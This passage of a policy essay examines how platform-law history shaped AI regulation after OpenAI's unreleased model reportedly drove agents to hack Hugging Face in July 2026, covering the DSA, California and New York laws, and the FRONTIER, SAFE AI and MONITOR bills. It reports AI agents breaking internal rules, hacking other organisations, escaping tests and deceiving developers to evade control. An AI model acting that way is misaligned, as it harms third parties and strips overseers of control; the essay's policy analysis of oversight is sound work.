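ChatGPT's search function easily passed the DSA's user threshold, and the Commission designated it six weeks after OpenAI discovered the attack. But the model that did most of the hacking had no public users. OpenAI described the model in July as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and called it a research prototype that the company had never planned to release.

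A developer's most capable model will often have few or no users, because companies train and test a model before they sell it. It may also have fewer safeguards than the public version. OpenAI's filters for public use were off during the evaluation because they would have hidden what the model could do. A threshold based on user numbers would therefore direct officials to the older model with more safeguards.

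The user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act suits some alignment problems. A chatbot that flatters people does more damage with 500 million users than with 500, so the threshold is a reasonable way to find the services where sycophancy matters most. But it can miss agents capable of hacking, which need no users to do damage.

The AI Act avoids this mistake by counting the computing power used in training, but its duties may not apply until the model is released. American states have gone a little further. Huxiu notes that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, counts the computing power used in retraining, and that an Illinois law mentions development as well as deployment. But the main disclosure duties in these laws begin at deployment. The laws cover internal use less directly, through risk assessments and yearly outside audits.

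### Can other laws do the work?

The best reply to these criticisms is that they fault platform law for missing problems it wasn't written to address. Legislators wrote Section 230, the DSA and India's IT Rules to deal with content posted by users. The US, the EU and India all have separate laws against breaking into computers, as well as rules on negligence and misleading the public. Nothing in Section 230 stops an American prosecutor from using those laws against OpenAI. On this view, officials can deal with alignment problems under existing law if they choose the right statute.

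American officials quickly turned to other laws. In August, fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and the Iowa Attorney General said the coalition saw an "imminent risk of substantial harm". The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. The week before, OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

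California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court has to ask what OpenAI could have expected and what precautions it took, and the warnings of May and June will be important evidence on both. This approach suits the case well because the court doesn't have to decide who published what, or whether an agent can intend anything.

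California may also have an advantage over other states. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI promised in the agreement that an internal committee would review each model's safety and security. Unlike Section 230 and the DSA, that promise covers a model before anyone outside the company uses it.

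The reply is right about the break-in but less convincing about everything that led up to it. The states acted because Hugging Face had suffered a harm they could point to. Hacking law is also difficult to apply because a court has to find a person responsible, and no human told the agents to attack. Officials cannot count on victims to bring their own cases either. Huxiu notes that Hugging Face did not publicly pursue OpenAI but worked with it to repair the damage, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models' hacking abilities.

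The public depends largely on what OpenAI chose to reveal about the two months before the attack, when agents were already breaking rules inside the company. OpenAI deserves credit for letting METR and Redwood investigate, but it chose the dates, agreed the questions and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were any good.

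Platform regulation does offer a useful precedent here. The DSA requires very large services to pay for an independent audit. METR has proposed that AI companies log incidents of this kind systematically and submit the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. A legislature could apply either duty once a company discovers serious misconduct by its own agents, whether or not it has released the model.

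## How much platform history explains, and what else does

California and New York have already legislated about models that deceive their own developers, which officials who thought of AI only as a kind of social network would have had no reason to do. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several members of Congress have proposed going further. Platform history explains some of the content of these laws and proposals, but much of it has other causes.

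### Two state laws from before the break-in

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that an advanced model will contribute to large-scale death, injury or property damage in a single incident. They also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, these include a model using deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls. This is a concern about the model's goals, and developers must report such an incident even if no one has published anything or complained.

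The definition has a gap, though. Other kinds of incident generally count only if they cause harm, such as injury or loss of property. If an agent escaped from a test and its developer caught it before it did any harm, the developer might not have to report the escape unless the agent had also used deception.

AI experts shaped SB 53 more than platform lawyers did. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He then convened a working group led by AI experts. State senator Scott Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand SB 53 in July 2025, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law's disclosure duties resemble platforms' transparency reports, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence that they were borrowed.

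Newsom signed SB 53 within weeks of SB 243, the state's chatbot law. California's legislators had addressed chatbots' effects on children and models that escape control in the same session, but in separate bills. They have since added outside checks. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that a new law requires a state agency to designate independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028. Another sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029.

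### Congress before and after July 2026

Nineteen House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson on 10 August 2026 to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations, and that Anthropic had failed to notice for months. They feared that hospitals and banks could be next, and warned of mass unemployment. They did not mention social media, Section 230 or harmful posts, whereas senators had repeatedly brought up social media at their first big hearing on AI three years earlier.

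But these fears predate the July incident. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable before the break-in, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", Newsday reported. Other members asked about pornographic deepfakes, federal workers' use of chatbots and the war with Iran. Many were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because of its hacking ability.

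Mythos also prompted legislation. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that its cyber capabilities moved her to support a federal AI bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a mandatory "kill switch" for AI systems. Lieu's office said the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

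Platform history is easier to see in a letter of 16 September to the Senate's leaders (ARI, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) signed it with AI safety organisations such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Other signatories included Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and media, and Design It For Us, a youth campaign for safer social media. They wrote that experience had proven that "tech companies cannot be allowed to set their own rules", and they warned about loss of control and unreleased models. Years of disappointment with platforms may have given AI safety groups useful allies and a reason to distrust voluntary promises, even though the danger was new.

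### What the four federal bills borrow

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan project of Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of these things:

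- gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Only the first item is mainly about what a model tells people. The bill also makes loss of control a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt, and requires the largest developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. Both provisions could apply to a model with no public users.

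FRONTIER's clause on deception probably came from the two state laws, which covered models that deceive their developers. A discussion draft in June left such models out, but the July text put them back and also included the states' requirement that the harm come from a single incident. Judging by their wording, FRONTIER's definitions are closely related to state AI laws and have no obvious source in platform law. The term "very large frontier developer" recalls the DSA's "very large" platforms, but the bill measures size by revenue and spending on AI instead of number of users.

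By December 2026, Trahan had revised the bill and Obernolte was no longer formally attached to it. Two stronger rivals appeared that month. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

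| Bill | Parts that resemble platform law | Parts with closer models elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (July text) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits | Government-licensed verifiers; a test of benefits against risks, as in drug approval |
| **MONITOR Act** | Checks by independent organisations, a little like DSA audits | Approval before release, as with nuclear plants and drugs |
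| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and other transparency duties | Government evaluators inside companies, as in bank supervision; safety standards; emergency orders |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Little | A permanent prohibition and a new Cabinet department |

The entries for audits need care because FRONTIER's July text goes further than the DSA. The government would license verifiers and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. Supporters of this approach come from AI policy. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Andrew Freedman of the group Fathom praises a market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

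The SAFE AI Act also raises a different liability question from the Section 230 debate, which is about who counts as the publisher of harmful content such as libel. Hashim and colleagues explain that under the Act a developer would be liable for unintended actions its model takes against third parties. This is more like holding an owner responsible for a dog that bites a neighbour.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with alignment directly. It would let the government require "meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. In effect, the government could ban fully automated AI research. No platform law has a comparable limit. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so a developer could train and use several more generations of models before evaluators arrived.

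Members who want to protect children from chatbots have mostly used other bills. Schiff and Senator John Curtis introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which deals with harmful content, emotional dependence and the use of children's personal information (Office of Senator John Curtis, *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, covered both subjects in one plan. It proposes audits before release and standards for loss of human control, with a separate heading for children, workers and human oversight (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

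### Senators who fought over platforms

Josh Hawley is the clearest example of a senator who led on Section 230 and now leads on loss of control. In 2023 he sponsored the bill to end Section 230 protection for AI and did not include loss of control in his list of dangers. In September 2026 he wrote to Sam Altman about a planned Senate investigation of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack and asked 16 questions. LaCasse quotes him calling OpenAI's test "reckless" and demanding details of "other incidents of AI models going rogue".

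Amy Klobuchar, who had co-sponsored a bill on researchers' access to platform data, was negotiating an AI safety bill with Ted Cruz and John Thune that month. People who knew about the talks told the news site Semafor that the main reason for them was researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction.

Schiff did bring up platforms. "We failed on social media (and still are)," he wrote in September, and he added foreign interference online as a second failure. But in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) described the failure as leaving private companies to regulate themselves. He named a new danger, developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He also said he had been hearing about an existential threat for years, so the incidents did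 not introduce him to the idea.

Rep. Sara Jacobs makes a similar argument without naming social media. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she says, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," and then cites models that break out of tests and hack other companies.

These statements suggest that the fights over platform regulation had more effect on how much members of Congress trust technology companies than on which AI dangers they can recognise. Hawley and Klobuchar learned to treat loss of control as a serious problem while keeping their older concerns. But politicians tend to explain their positions by citing whatever is in the news, and a senator may not notice, or admit, that ten years of arguments about Facebook made them more ready to act.

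### What researchers have measured

Research on a larger number of politicians is some help here. The political scientist Daniel Schiff of Purdue University studied what members of Congress, the public and the New York Times wrote about AI from 2017 to 2019. The sample in Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, included 1,477 tweets from Congress and about 4.9 million from the public. Text analysis picked out three ways of framing AI:

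- innovation and the economy, in about 28 per cent of Congress's tweets;
- social and ethical effects, also in about 28 per cent;
- competition with other countries, in about 13 per cent.

The study then used statistical models of change over time and found that public attention to AI in general, and to its economic role, rose before attention in Congress did. It found no such pattern for public discussion of ethics. This fits the letter from Casar and colleagues, which mentions unemployment alongside escaped models, though one letter is weak evidence. Schiff cautions that the method can give only limited evidence of cause and effect.

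The data also end three years before ChatGPT, and Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame has become more common since. More importantly, none of the three frames separates out arguments that came from platform disputes, so a tweet about Facebook's algorithm and one about biased hiring software could both count as ethics.

Neither this study nor Leach's analysis of the Senate hearings measured the influence of platform history. A researcher could measure it by comparing members who had worked on platform bills with similar members who had not, and checking which AI dangers each group raised before and after July 2026. Interviews with the staff who drafted the definitions could also show which older laws they consulted.

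### Other explanations for the same policies

The simplest rival explanation is that officials use the powers they have. India's IT ministry already had power over the conditions of safe harbour, so it added its AI duties to those conditions. This explains India's labels and takedown deadlines at least as well as a habit of thinking in terms of platforms does. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because the ministry gets this power only from earlier platform law.

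Committees matter in Washington for the same reason. IAPP points out that Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House subcommittee for commerce, manufacturing and trade. FRONTIER developed from the commerce parts of their June draft and would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department. Some House Democrats want a select committee on AI, but LaCasse reports that members whose committees already oversee AI may resist it. In Brussels, the Commission supervises both platforms and advanced models, which helps explain why the two laws share some machinery. It doesn't explain why the Code of Practice covers deception and loss of control. A better explanation is that independent experts drafted the Code.

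Constitutional limits best explain why the United States and India differ on takedowns. An American official with an Indian official's takedown powers would soon face a First Amendment challenge, and the US federal takedown duty covers only intimate images. A rule about AI agents that break into computers raises fewer First Amendment problems, because hacking isn't the expression of an opinion. But free-speech law can't explain why India has no binding duty to report such a break-in.

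Competition with China explains much of Washington's earlier reluctance. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, describes an administration that wanted to win the AI race and remove burdensome rules while the states kept legislating. On 3 March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Its chair, Ted Budd, opened with a warning about China, and three of the four witnesses came from industry. They talked about hospitals, factories and robots, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026). One reported that industrial AI had halved the time machines stood idle. Concerns about productivity and China drew the hearing away from extreme risks, and old quarrels about content moderation played no visible part.

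But China was still a rival after July, so competition with it can't explain why Congress changed course. The administration changed course too, and by early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up that autumn, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Competition with China also explains little about the EU, which adopted binding rules for advanced models in 2024 despite its own worries about falling behind.

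Lobbying probably affects a bill's strength more than its subject. OpenAI wrote to congressional offices on 9 September urging them to pass "foundational" safety legislation, so at least one large company wanted a federal law. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers much weaker than FRONTIER. The draft would arguably have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, added pressure by signing a July statement on pacing AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response to that statement.

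The argument over preemption shows the limits of lobbying. Technology companies have generally wanted one national rule, and the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September combined preemption with a duty of care and the power to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Many Democrats refused to accept FRONTIER on those terms, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. Memories of Section 230 may have strengthened that resistance, as Carson hoped, but a California Democrat could also simply want to protect the state's laws.

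Voters are the remaining influence. Representative Bill Foster told Politico that AI was consistently among the top issues for people in his district. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent supported a guaranteed way to shut systems down. That figure probably overstates the political pressure, because respondents could agree without giving anything up. In India, where deepfakes and fraud already have many victims, public complaints help explain why the ministry wrote the rules it did. In the United States, public complaints could support a bill on jobs, children or rogue agents, so they help explain why Congress acted on AI but not which bill it will choose.

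### What three governments cannot establish

India, the EU and the United States differ in too many ways for anyone to measure how much platform history matters. India has a ministry with wide powers over intermediaries, a large deepfake problem and few developers of the most advanced models. Any of these could produce a policy of labels and takedowns. The United States has the leading developers and the First Amendment, and the victim of the July attack is based there.

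All three governments also fought over platforms before they took up AI. To see what officials would have done without that experience, a researcher would need a government that had largely avoided the fight but still had to regulate advanced models. Changes within each country are more useful evidence. Between June and August 2026, neither Hawley's history with platforms nor the text of Section 230 changed. The main changes were in what AI agents had done and how much the public knew about it.
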